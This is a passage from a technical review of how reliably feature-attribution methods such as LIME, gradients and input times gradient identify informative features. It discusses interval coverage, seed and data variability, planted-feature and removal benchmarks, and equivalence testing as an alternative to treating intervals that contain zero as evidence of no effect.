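They also measured coverage by building 95% intervals from 100 perturbed inputs and checking how often these contained the coefficient that LIME gave with 10,000. The intervals contained it between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time across two tabular datasets and eleven classes of images. This is good evidence that BayesLIME predicts how far LIME's coefficient would move with more queries. The "true" value in this test is another LIME fit to the same model, so the test doesn't measure whether the feature matters in the world.

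A narrow interval does not show that the coefficient describes the model well. As the number of queries grows, the uncertainty about the coefficient falls to zero, but the gap between the model and the linear fit remains. In the earlier example, where LIME fits a straight line to x₀² between −1 and 1, the interval closes in on zero while the line still misses the function by about 0.30 at a typical point. BayesLIME reports the size of this error separately, so an analyst who looks only at the interval will miss the poor fit.

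The width is also a poor guide to a feature's importance. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* measured the correlation between a feature's score and its run-to-run uncertainty, using 100 inputs from each of two datasets. The average correlation was 0.13 on the diabetes data and 0.01 on synthetic data.

Rerunning LIME also doesn't vary the method used to perturb the input. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) examined this choice for classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic, in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. Ordinary LIME can generate records that could never occur, such as one whose longest packet is shorter than its average packet. Their modified version picks a network protocol, draws the discrete features from real records that use that protocol, perturbs the continuous features and then repairs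 any values that break a list of rules.

They reran both versions and compared the top-ranked features from different runs. Their overlap measure divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one list, so two lists of five that share four features have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67.

| Settings | Average overlap, ordinary LIME | Average overlap, modified LIME |
|---|---|---|
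| Three classifiers on two of the datasets | 1.00 | 0.575 |
| The same classifiers on the other two datasets | 0.31 | 0.58 |

In the top row, ordinary LIME had perfect overlap in all six settings, while the modified version scored between 0.39 and 0.86. The overlap therefore depended on how the inputs were perturbed, and more queries cannot remove that dependence, because each way of perturbing leads to its own final coefficients. An analyst who saw only the perfect scores might have missed this and concluded that the explanation was certain. The modified version raised the overlap in the other six settings, so it is not always less stable. El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed the sampling and the repairs together, so the comparison does not show which change caused the difference. They also do not report how many features they put on each list or how many times they reran LIME.

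### Training seeds

For *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. They divided the size of the average gradient map by the size of the standard deviation across the networks. The ratio averaged between 0.44 and 0.59, so the differences between networks were about twice as large as the pattern they shared. The networks were almost equally accurate, scoring between 87.4% and 89.1% on photographs of ten kinds of object.

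An interval for a feature's scores can contain zero even when the confidence interval for their mean does not. Suppose a feature's gradient has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 over 20 seeds. If the scores are roughly normal, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, or between about −1.5 and 2.5. The standard error of the mean is 1/√20 = 0.22. Multiplying this by 2.09, the t value for 20 observations, gives a margin of 0.47 and a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 0.03 to 0.97.

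| Interval | 20 seeds | 80 seeds, same mean and spread | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% range of the scores | −1.5 to 2.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | What score might another network have after training on the same data? |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 0.03 to 0.97 | 0.28 to 0.72 | What is the average score over all possible seeds? |

The range matters to someone who has trained one network and wants to know whether its gradient is typical. That one gradient is a weak guide here, because about 31% of networks would give the feature a negative score. Someone who averages the predictions of many networks needs the mean instead. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient of the average prediction equals the average of the gradients at almost every input. The interval for the mean therefore describes the gradient of a very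 large ensemble.

Neither interval shows what would happen with different training data. Linear regression is a clear example because it has a single best solution that does not depend on a seed. In the earlier example with two features at a correlation of 0.99, retraining with 20 seeds on the same 100 samples would give the same coefficients every time, so the interval over seeds would have zero width, even though the standard error of each coefficient is 0.71.

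In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues tested whether networks that behave alike also have similar attributions. They fine-tuned one pretrained speech network nine times for each task, using a different random seed each time. The tasks were identifying a speaker, identifying the speaker's gender and recognising parts of a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task, and the nine networks nearly always gave the same answers.

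For each pair of networks, Shen and colleagues calculated what share of the top 20% of attributions the two had in common. For two random rankings, this share would be about 0.2. They computed attributions for the raw sound wave, for a spectrogram (which splits the sound into frequencies over time) and for the network's own first-stage encoding of the sound. Agreement stayed below 0.6 for most combinations of method and input. Integrated gradients generally had the highest agreement, with a median of about 0.7 for gender with the network's encoding, though agreement varied widely between pairs of networks. In most cases LIME was barely above the shuffled baseline. The choice of attribution method generally affected agreement more than the type of input did.

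Adding up the scores over longer stretches of sound did not increase agreement between networks. Perturbing whole words increased it greatly, but only on the command tasks. Shen and colleagues suggest that a command depends on a few specific words, so the networks have little room to differ. A speaker's voice provides clues throughout a recording, so networks can rely on different ones and still reach the same answer. If this explanation is right, a wide interval over seeds can indicate plentiful information.

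Some of LIME's disagreement probably came from LIME itself, because the score for each network also includes the noise from its random perturbations. An analyst can separate the two sources by rerunning LIME on one network. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across networks, with one run for each, and 0.08 across repeated runs on a single network. If the sources are independent, their variances add, so the differences between networks have a standard deviation of

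√(0.10² − 0.08²) = 0.06

Using four times as many queries would halve the 0.08 and reduce the total from 0.10 to about 0.07, but adding more queries could never reduce the total below 0.06.

### Thirteen coral samples

A study of heat stress in coral varied the seed and the data separately. Victor (2026), in *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, used a dataset with only 13 samples but 90,579 features, including genes, proteins and bacteria. The networks had to tell heat-stressed samples from the others. (Vertical federated learning lets laboratories that hold different measurements of the same samples train a joint model without pooling their data.)

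Victor trained each network briefly, kept the 1,300 features with the largest absolute gradients, then trained further on those. For comparison, a t-test picked the features that differed most clearly between the two groups of samples. The study measured how similar the selections were on a scale where 0 means no more similar than random choices and 1 means identical.

| Selection method | Different seeds, same training samples | Same seed, different training samples |
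|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradients | 0.00 to 0.06 | 0.13 to 0.30 |
| t-test | 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.73 |

The t-test gets a perfect score because its calculation does not use a seed, so it always returns the same features from the same data. This does not make its selection certain. In the last column, each training set left out one of the 13 samples, so any two sets shared 11 of their 12 samples. Replacing that one sample still changed a substantial part of the t-test's selection.

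The gradients depended even more on the seed than on the data. Victor explains that the networks had hardly moved from their random starting weights when the gradients were computed, so the result may not apply to well-trained networks. The joint models still classified the samples well. With equal numbers of features from each type of measurement, their average AUROC was 0.93 on features chosen by gradients and 0.94 on features chosen at random, so good predictions did not show that the gradients had found the right features.

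### Resampled data

When an analyst retrains the model on 10,000 bootstrap samples instead of 1,000, the histogram is smoother but about as wide. Only more data makes it narrower. In ordinary regression, quadrupling the number of rows halves the standard error.

Smaller subsamples can make the interval far too narrow. If each subsample contains a random 90% of the rows, the subsamples overlap so much that an average computed on each one varies only a third as much as it would across new datasets. An analyst can correct for the overlap, but a plain percentile range doesn't include that correction.

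Resampling also cannot reveal an error that every fit shares. Ridge regression, for example, pulls the coefficients of correlated features towards each other. Suppose the target depends only on x₁, with a coefficient of 1, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. With 100 samples, both features scaled to a variance of 1, and a ridge penalty of 1, the coefficients average about 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. Refitting on resampled data gives coefficients spread around these values rather than the true values of 1 and 0. Similarly, if the hospital that supplied the data used a faulty scanner, every bootstrap sample contains measurements affected by the fault.

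In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) measured how often such an interval contains the true score. They simulated datasets of 100 samples with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. The score was the average absolute Shapley value, which for linear models like these is normally the average size of input times gradient. They built a naive interval by explaining 100 refitted ridge regressions. It was meant to contain the true score 95% of the time but did so only 51%. In a separate illustration where only x₁ mattered, the refitted models consistently underestimated its importance.

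### Three intervals with a coverage guarantee

Marx and colleagues propose three replacements for the naive interval. All three are meant to contain the score of the best possible model, which is the true relationship if the assumed form of the model is right.

The frequentist interval is based on the fact that the true model should fit the data nearly as well as any other. Learning theory gives a margin ε such that, with 95% probability, every model's average error on the training data is within ε of its average error on the population. The true model has the lowest population error, so its training error is then at most 2ε above the best-fitting model's. The analyst searches all the models within 2ε of the lowest training error and reports the smallest and largest attributions among them.

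The Bayesian interval takes percentiles of the attribution over models drawn from the exact posterior. The conformal interval is for analysts who cannot sample from that posterior. They draw a model from the prior, use it to generate artificial targets for the real inputs, train a new model on those targets and measure how far its attribution is from the first model's. They repeat this many times. The interval is the attribution of the model trained on the real data, plus or minus roughly the 95th percentile of these errors.

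| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Coverage when the prior has the wrong mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 0.25 | not applicable |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 | not applicable |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 | 75% |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 | 99% |

The naive interval was about a quarter as wide as it needed to be. The frequentist interval always contained the true score, but it was nearly 4 wide and the typical true score in this simulation was only about 0.64, so it excluded almost nothing. The Bayesian and conformal intervals did well with the right prior. When Marx and colleagues drew the true models from a distribution with a different mean, the Bayesian interval missed the true score a quarter of the time. The conformal interval became slightly wider and stayed reliable in this test, although its guarantee also assumes the right prior.

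These simulations test whether an interval contains the true score, but not the zero-interval rule, because the score is an average of absolute values and so is never negative. They also use linear models, for which a prior is easy to choose. Marx and colleagues also apply the conformal method to neural networks and note that a meaningful prior for the weights is difficult to choose.

### Why coverage is hard to check

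A coverage test needs a known true value, but attributions have several candidates for it. In the earlier example of x₀², LIME's coefficient settles at zero, while the gradient at x₀ = 0.9 is 1.8. A well-calibrated 95% interval around LIME's estimate contains this zero 95% of the time and the gradient almost never. A claim of "95% coverage" therefore means little unless the analyst names the quantity the interval should contain.

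If that quantity is the gradient of the true relationship, nobody knows it for a real dataset. Researchers have to simulate data from a known function, and the result applies to the real problem only as far as the simulation resembles it. The test also takes a lot of computation, since checking an interval based on 20 retrained networks with 100 simulated datasets means training 2,000 networks. Even then, the standard error of the measured coverage is about 2 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish 95% coverage from 92%.

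Intervals with good coverage for features with real effects may not have good coverage for useless ones. The coverage theorem described earlier does not hold when the true effect is zero, and a test that averages over many features can hide this failure. Simulation evidence for the zero-interval rule must include how often the intervals exclude zero for features designed to be useless, and how often they contain zero for features designed to be informative.

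### Draws from an approximate posterior

An exact posterior would combine uncertainty from the limited data with uncertainty about which solution is right. With neural networks, analysts have to sample from an approximation, and its errors directly affect the width of the interval.

The approximation in nFBST, for example, treats all the weights as independent. This can understate uncertainty, as the earlier regression with two nearly identical features shows. The data determine only the sum of the two coefficients well, so in the exact posterior the coefficients are strongly negatively correlated, and each has a standard deviation of about 0.71. An approximation with independent coefficients cannot represent that correlation. When it is fitted with the standard criterion for variational inference, it keeps the right means but shrinks both standard deviations to 0.10.

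The approximation's 95% intervals would contain the true coefficient only about 22% of the time. For the useless feature x₂, the interval would exclude zero in about 78% of datasets, so the rule would usually keep the feature. Drawing a million samples from this approximation would not help, because the approximation is too narrow. The weights of a neural network are harder to analyse than two regression coefficients, but the example shows that an interval can be narrow because of the approximation rather than the data.

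A posterior can also have several peaks. *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yallup, Handley and colleagues, 2022) calls the true posterior of a Bayesian neural network "massively multimodal". Most of the peaks represent the same function, since swapping two hidden nodes along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the output. The paper shows that peaks with different functions remain even in very simple networks. An approximation that explores only one peak will miss the attributions from the others.

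Bykov and colleagues looked for such differences in the attributions themselves. They trained a small network on pictures of clothing and used dropout, which switches off nodes at random, to produce many versions of it. For one picture of trousers, a clustering method sorted the gradient maps into seven groups, each highlighting different areas. Averaging the maps would have hidden these patterns. Bykov and colleagues caution that the groups need not correspond to separate peaks of the posterior. They clustered absolute gradients, so the groups also don't distinguish positive gradients from negative ones.

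Bykov and colleagues' test on handwritten digits is more informative about intervals. They placed the digits on photographic backgrounds and trained 100 networks with different starting weights. They scored every pixel with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method closely related to input times gradient, and computed the 5th and 95th percentiles of each pixel's score across the networks. They then measured how well each percentile ranked the digit's pixels above the background, again using the AUROC.

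| Summary of the 100 scores | AUROC for finding the digit |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.50 |
| 95th percentile | 0.88 |

The average score was no better than guessing at distinguishing the digit's pixels from the background. But the digit's pixels usually had both a lower 5th percentile and a higher 95th percentile, so their intervals were wider because the networks disagreed more about them. Treating pixels as uninformative when their intervals contained zero would have removed much of the digit. Where the 5th percentile was positive, almost all of the positive score lay on the digit. Two approximate posteriors, built from single networks, gave similar AUROCs. Part of the extra width may come from brightness, since scores multiplied by the input tend to be larger for bright pixels.

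Networks that make the same predictions can also have gradients of opposite sign for the same feature. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical in the data. The models f = x₁ and f = 2x₂ − x₁ then fit equally well, but the gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. If half of 100 posterior draws have gradients close to 1 and the other half close to −1, the average is about zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.2. More draws would narrow the interval around zero, even though none of the models has a gradient near zero.

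A percentile interval for the same draws runs from about −1.2 to 1.2, so it also contains zero. The highest-density region that nFBST uses would split into two pieces, one around −1 and one around 1, and exclude zero. nFBST would therefore keep the feature, provided its approximate posterior included both groups. A histogram of the draws would show the two groups, but the endpoints of the percentile interval would look the same as those of a single broad group centred on zero.

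## How well the scores find features known to matter

An interval around an attribution score can have the right width even when the score picks out the wrong features. Researchers look for such errors by building cases where they know part of the answer. They plant informative features in the data, remove the features a method ranks highest, or replace a trained model's weights with random ones. Each kind of test has its own flaws, and a score can do well on one and badly on another.

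### Planted words

Sarpong and Commey summarise a planted-feature test for text classifiers that Bastings and colleagues proposed in 2022. The tester inserts words that reveal the label, checks that the trained model relies on them, and then looks at how highly each method ranks them.

Checking that the model uses the planted feature is essential, because if it doesn't, a score of zero is correct but the test counts it as an error.

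Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, used Bastings and colleagues' measures to compare several methods on sentences from film reviews. They gave every sentence a random label, so that its original words did not predict the label. Then they made the label predictable by inserting a word such as "terrible" or "excellent", inserting a whole sentence, or replacing common words throughout. For example, they changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "a" for one label and "the" for the other. A model trained on such data can be accurate only by using the planted words.

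The table gives each method's precision. If a sentence contains three planted words, for example, precision is the share of the three top-ranked words that are planted.

| Planted text | Gradient | LIME | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word, for both labels | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| One word, for one label only | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| A sentence, for both labels | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| A sentence, for one label only | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
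| Replaced words, for both labels | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Replaced words, for one label only | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

Both methods did far better than chance, and LIME found a single planted word every time. The gradient's precision was 0.51, but most of its errors were near misses. When there is only one word to find, ranking it second counts as a complete miss. On average, the planted word was 8% of the way down the gradient's ranking, compared with 6% for LIME, which always ranked it first.

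The results for sentences and replacements are harder to interpret because the planted words were redundant. In "A total waste of time," for example, a model can rely on "waste" alone. A method that correctly showed this could still have low precision.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) found a different problem with gradients in an earlier test on images. Each image stacked a handwritten digit and an uninformative pattern in random order. The gradients of ordinary networks were large on both halves, although only the digit identified the class. Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes had gradients that concentrated on the digit. But an ordinary network has to respond to a digit in either half, so changing pixels in the pattern may change its output. If it does, the large gradients correctly show what the network is sensitive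 to, but they are misleading about where the information is in that image.

### Removing the highest-ranked features

Real data have no planted answer, so testers often remove the features with the highest scores and measure how much the prediction changes. Zhou and Shah did this with an ordinary sentiment classifier, deleting words one at a time from the highest-ranked down. The predicted probability fell by an average of 0.68 for LIME, 0.33 for gradients and 0.22 for a random ranking. By this measure, gradients were not much better than the random ranking, although they had nearly matched LIME on planted sentences.

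Deleting words may lower the probability even if those words didn't matter, because a sentence with half its words missing is unlike the training data and may confuse the model. The test also favours LIME, because LIME calculates its scores by querying the model on sentences with words missing, while the gradient uses only the complete sentence.

Zhou and Shah raise another difficulty, which is that testers can optimise a removal measure directly. They searched for the word order that did best on the deletion test and a companion test that inserts words, and it achieved an average fall of 0.74. If a test deletes one word at a time from the full sentence, a method that scores each word by exactly that deletion is unbeatable by definition. A high mark may therefore show only that a method and a test define importance in the same way. (Zhou and Shah draw a more positive conclusion and recommend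 the search as an explainer, since it also did well on most of their other tests.)

Under a measure called infidelity, the best attribution depends on how the tester changes the input. Sarpong and Commey describe infidelity as the average squared gap between the output change that the attributions predict and the actual change. Suppose the model is f(x) = x² and the input is x = 1. If the tester removes the feature by setting it to zero, the output falls by 1, so the best attribution is 1. If the tester instead adds and subtracts small amounts of noise, the best attribution is the gradient, 2.

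In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model after each removal to address unfamiliar inputs. The tester then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random features. But this tests whether a new model can do without the feature, not whether the original model used it. If two features are duplicates, removing either one and retraining doesn't reduce accuracy, even if the original model relied entirely on the one removed. Methods that rank suppressors highly also do better on removal tests, as described earlier.

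### A benchmark with 20 features

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared five attribution methods on tabular data with planted features. One of them, also called AGOP-IxG, is Katakam's own variant of input times gradient. It strengthens the parts of each gradient that point in directions common across the training data, removes the parts in rare directions, and then multiplies the result by the input's distance from the average.

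Each of the three synthetic tasks had 5,000 samples, 20 features and three classes. The designer calculated a score for each class, added noise, and labelled each sample with the class that had the highest score. In the linear task, the scores were weighted sums of the first five features. The other tasks used these formulas:

| Class score | Sparse task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | sin(x₀) + x₁² | x₀x₁ + x₂ |
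| s₁ | x₂x₃ + x₄ | x₃x₄ + x₅ |
| s₂ | cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃² | x₀x₃ + x₁x₄ |

The remaining 14 or 15 features in each task were noise. Katakam trained a network with four hidden layers on each dataset and repeated the experiment with four seeds. Test accuracy was 92% on the linear task, 85% on the sparse task and 84% on the interaction task.

Katakam calculated the true attributions by applying input times gradient to the formulas instead of the network. The comparison used only inputs that the network classified correctly. It measured the rank correlation between true and estimated attributions, the share of the true top features that each method found, and the share of the total score that went to noise features.

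| Task | Method | Rank correlation | Top features found | Score on noise features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.066 |
| Linear | LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 |
| Linear | SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| Linear | Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.245 |
| Linear | Input times gradient | 0.521 | 0.643 | 0.299 |
| Sparse | AGOP-IxG | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.244 |
| Sparse | SHAP | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.409 |
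| Sparse | Integrated gradients | 0.403 | 0.441 | 0.453 |
| Sparse | Input times gradient | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.461 |
| Sparse | LIME | 0.358 | 0.423 | 0.619 |
| Interaction | AGOP-IxG | 0.534 | 0.521 | 0.402 |
| Interaction | SHAP | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
| Interaction | Integrated gradients | 0.432 | 0.463 | 0.526 |
| Interaction | Input times gradient | 0.431 | 0.467 | 0.536 |
| Interaction | LIME | 0.230 | 0.367 | 0.629 |

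LIME found over 90% of the top features in the linear task. In the interaction task, where a random ranking would find 30%, it did little better than chance because interactions largely cancel out in its straight-line fit. Input times gradient came last on the linear task, even though the true attributions were also calculated as input times gradient. The error must therefore come from the network, whose slope at a single point can differ considerably from the slope of the function that generated the labels. LIME averages over a neighbourhood, which smooths out some of those irregularities.

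The rank correlations are better than they look, because with the usual treatment of ties, even a method that put the five real features in exactly the right order would score only about 0.76. The 15 noise features in the linear task all have a true attribution of zero and tie for last place, but the methods give them slightly different scores. LIME's 0.696 is close to the 0.76 limit.

The true attributions are also questionable. A label depends only on which class score is highest, so a feature with the same weight in all three scores would never affect the label. Katakam's formula would still give that feature a nonzero attribution, and would penalise a method for correctly showing that the network did not use it.

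Some of the score on noise features may also correctly reflect what the networks do. On the sparse and interaction tasks, the networks reached 100% accuracy on training data in which random noise had changed some of the labels, so they must have memorised those labels, possibly using noise features. If so, a filter that removes rare gradient directions would bring the scores closer to the data but hide part of what the networks do.

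The benchmark provides little evidence about the zero-interval rule because Katakam converts all scores to absolute values and scales them to add up to 1. A method that gets the size of an effect right but its direction wrong still receives full marks. Noise features get small positive scores, so the results do not show whether their signed scores would scatter around zero.

Katakam also ran a removal test with retraining on two real datasets, one on income and one on credit card default. The test removed up to half of the features and calculated the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area means that the method found features whose removal reduced accuracy more.

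| Method | Income | Credit card default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Input times gradient | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

The differences are small, and the order of the methods changes between datasets. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features, but the results include no random ranking to support this. Removing features from the credit model shows especially little about which ones matter, because the original model was no more accurate than always predicting "no default". Its accuracy was 77.4%, and about 78% of the customers in that dataset did not default.

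### Known equations: the Lorenz system

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, calculated the true sensitivities from the equations of a physical system. They used the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos derived from a model of fluid convection:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The three values trace a path with two lobes. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to predict x, y and z a quarter of a time unit ahead, and its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9999. They also used the equations to calculate how much a small change in each starting value would alter each later value. These derivatives served as the reference for the network's gradients. Multiplying them by the starting values gave a reference for input times gradient, and averaging them along a path gave one for integrated gradients.

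| Type of agreement | With the method's own reference | With another method's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign | 90% to 100% | 65% to 76% |
| Correlation between sizes | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.19 to 0.33 |

The network's scores matched the physics closely when the researchers compared them with the right quantity. The correlations for matching references leave out one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, which agreed less well. The gradients had almost no correlation with the scores of the input-times-gradient family (between −0.08 and 0.02 when the scores kept their signs), so the two measure different things.

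Gradient and input-times-gradient scores differ most clearly near the centre of the butterfly, where x and y are close to zero. A small change there can send the system into the other lobe, so the gradients for x and y are largest. Input times gradient still scores both variables low, because it multiplies those gradients by values close to zero. An analyst using the zero-interval rule could therefore dismiss x and y where the forecast is most sensitive to them.

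The choice of baseline causes this. In the original units, a baseline of zero means x = y = z = 0, a state off the butterfly that the system never visits. If the analyst standardises the data first, zero becomes the average state. This hardly affects x and y, which average about zero anyway, but z averages about 23.5. At z = 24, the score for z is 24 times the gradient in the original units, but only 0.5 times the gradient when z is measured from its average. In the original units z is positive, so its score always has the same sign as the gradient, but after standardising, the score has the opposite sign to the gradient whenever z is below its average. Higgs and colleagues note that the average may not be a state the system can reach either.

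A network could forecast accurately and still yield inaccurate explanations. For most methods, agreement with the matching reference was worst in the stable lobes, where the network forecast best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still predict well. Higgs and colleagues also describe work by Tian and colleagues (2026) on the AI weather model GraphCast, whose gradients were exact for the network but overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold compared with a conventional weather model.

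These results are the best case for gradients, since the system has only three variables and the training data contained no measurement noise. When calculating sign agreement, Higgs and colleagues also excluded the smallest quarter of the true effects, where numerical noise dominates the sign. The high agreement therefore does not measure whether the scores can distinguish a small effect from none, which matters most for the zero-interval rule. The study did not include LIME.

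### Photographs with outlined objects

In tests on photographs, the object that the classifier should recognise often serves as the planted feature. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives new methods by reinterpreting gradients and related methods as the outcome of a two-player game. It compares the new methods with existing ones on three image classifiers, using 565 photographs with outlined objects.

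The table gives the share of the total score inside the object and how often the highest-scoring pixel was inside it. The last two columns give the average class score as the researchers removed the top-ranked pixels or square patches. Lower numbers are better in those two columns. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Method | Score inside object | Top pixel inside object | Class score, removing pixels | Class score, removing patches |
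|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Gradient | 0.522 (0.501–0.542) | 0.738 (0.701–0.773) | 10.96 (10.55–11.37) | 6.470 (6.212–6.731) |
| VGG-16 | LIME | 0.603 (0.585–0.622) | 0.972 (0.958–0.984) | 12.62 (12.17–13.06) | 5.785 (5.551–6.015) |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient | 0.481 (0.459–0.504) | 0.556 (0.515–0.596) | 5.91 (5.78–6.04) | 5.027 (4.900–5.151) |
| ResNet-50 | LIME | 0.553 (0.533–0.572) | 0.926 (0.903–0.947) | 5.99 (5.88–6.11) | 4.759 (4.630–4.881) |
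| ViT-B/16 | Gradient | 0.411 (0.389–0.432) | 0.361 (0.322–0.402) | 8.08 (7.94–8.22) | 6.033 (5.905–6.154) |
| ViT-B/16 | LIME | 0.535 (0.515–0.553) | 0.897 (0.871–0.922) | 7.68 (7.54–7.82) | 5.376 (5.242–5.505) |

These intervals differ from those the zero-interval rule uses. The researchers resampled the photographs 10,000 times and recalculated each method's average result, so the interval from 0.501 to 0.542 shows how precisely the study measured the gradient's average performance on VGG-16. It does not measure the attribution of any one pixel, or how much that attribution would change if someone retrained the network. A method can have a narrow interval here and still give very unstable scores for individual features.

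LIME outperformed the gradient on both measures that use the outlines. On a second set of photographs, its top pixel was inside the object 78.5% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the gradient. But that measure favoured LIME, because it scored about 80 regions of similar colour and all the pixels in a region tied. The researchers counted a hit if any pixel in the top region was inside the object. When they instead drew a single pixel from the top region, KernelSHAP, which uses the same kind of regions, no longer ranked first on ViT-B/16.

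In the removal tests on VGG-16, the gradient did better when the researchers removed individual pixels, and LIME did better when they removed patches. Patches resemble the regions that LIME switches on and off, so this result fits Zhou and Shah's point that a test favours methods with a definition of importance similar to its own.

*Playing the Network Backward* also warns that agreement with an outline is not the same as faithfulness to the model. If a classifier recognises a boat partly by the water around it, an accurate explanation should give the water a high score, which the outline test would count as an error.

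### Random weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that needs no planted feature. The tester replaces a trained model's weights with random ones and recalculates the attributions. If the attributions hardly change, they cannot explain what the model learned. Guided backpropagation, a modified form of the gradient that was popular for its sharp pictures, failed the test. Sarpong and Commey list plain gradients and input times gradient among the methods that passed.

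*Playing the Network Backward* repeated the test with newer models. It measured how similar the maps from the original and randomised networks were in their ranking of pixels by score size and, separately, in their visible edges and outlines. A value near zero means the maps had little in common.

| Classifier | Gradient, ranking | LIME, ranking | Gradient, outlines | LIME, outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
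| VGG-16 | 0.013 | 0.257 | 0.009 | 0.864 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.148 | constant map | 0.134 | constant map |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.003 | 0.248 | 0.041 | 0.861 |

The gradients depended strongly on the learned weights. LIME's rankings also changed a lot when the weights were randomised, but its outlines barely did, because LIME takes its regions from the photograph before it queries the model. Someone judging by eye could mistake those outlines for something the network had learned. This problem does not affect tabular data, which have no such regions. On ResNet-50, the randomised network's output no longer depended on the regions, so LIME correctly gave every region the same score.

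The study did not repeat the test for input times gradient, but it did test a closely related method, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. On VGG-16, its rank correlation was 0.341, the highest of any method tested. Multiplying by the input may partly explain this, since the photograph stays the same when the weights change.

Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that the similarity can remain high because some of the input's structure survives the randomisation, which also makes the test harder to interpret. The test can expose a bad method, but passing it cannot show that a score is accurate, because a program that drew new random scores each time without using the model would pass easily.

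### Where the rankings conflict

Results for LIME conflict largely because the effects being tested had different shapes. LIME did best when a feature pushed the output in one direction across the range it sampled, as a planted word or a linear term does. It did worst with interactions, and it came last in the nFBST simulations described earlier, where the true answer was the slope at a single point. A LIME score near zero is therefore most informative when the analyst has separate evidence that the feature does not interact with others.

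The gradient closely matched the known derivatives in the Lorenz system and responded strongly to changes in the model's weights, but it did poorly in word-deletion tests. It measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, and deleting a word is a large change. The gradient is therefore the most dependable of the three scores for describing what the model does near an input, but a weaker guide to which features a prediction needs.

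There is less evidence on input times gradient, because none of these studies compared it with both of the other scores. In Katakam's results, it did worse than LIME on the linear task and better on the other two. It has the same irregular local slopes as the gradient, and the Lorenz results show that the baseline can also hide a variable where that variable matters most.

Most of these tests measure whether a method ranks large effects above small ones. The zero-interval rule has to separate small effects from none, which is harder. A method can rank the five strongest features first and still fail to distinguish the sixth from noise. The nFBST simulations come closer to testing the rule because they measured how many real features the method missed.

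## What it takes to conclude that a feature is uninformative

Suppose the 95% confidence interval for one feature's gradient runs from −0.02 to 0.03, and the interval for another's runs from −1.5 to 1.9. The first interval is compatible only with tiny effects, while the second is compatible with no effect, a strong positive effect or a strong negative one. The zero-interval rule treats the two features alike because both intervals contain zero.

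Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) write in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that reading non-significant results as "no effect" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. An interval can contain zero because the effect is absent or because the data are too few or too noisy to reveal it.

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. The interval from −1.5 to 1.9 implies a standard error of about 0.87. If the true gradient were 1, an interval of that width would exclude zero only about 21% of the time. The narrow interval implies a standard error of about 0.013, so it would almost certainly have excluded zero if the true gradient were 1. Low power also explains why nFBST missed the weak feature x₆ in the earlier toy function.

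### Equivalence testing

To support a claim of no effect, the analyst chooses d, the smallest effect that would matter, and calls the effect negligible only if the whole interval lies between −d and d. This is an equivalence test, and its standard form is two one-sided tests, one against effects of d or more and one against effects of −d or less. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, point out that running each test at the 5% level is the same as checking a 90% interval. Using a 95% interval is stricter.

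Hait (2026), in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?*, calls an effect negligible if its interval lies inside the band, meaningful if the interval lies entirely outside, and unresolved otherwise. With d = 0.1, the two approaches compare as follows.

| Interval for the gradient | Zero-interval rule | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 to 0.03 | Uninformative | Negligible |
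| −1.5 to 1.9 | Uninformative | Unresolved |
| 0.02 to 0.06 | Informative | Negligible |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | Informative | Unresolved |
| 0.15 to 0.45 | Informative | Meaningful |

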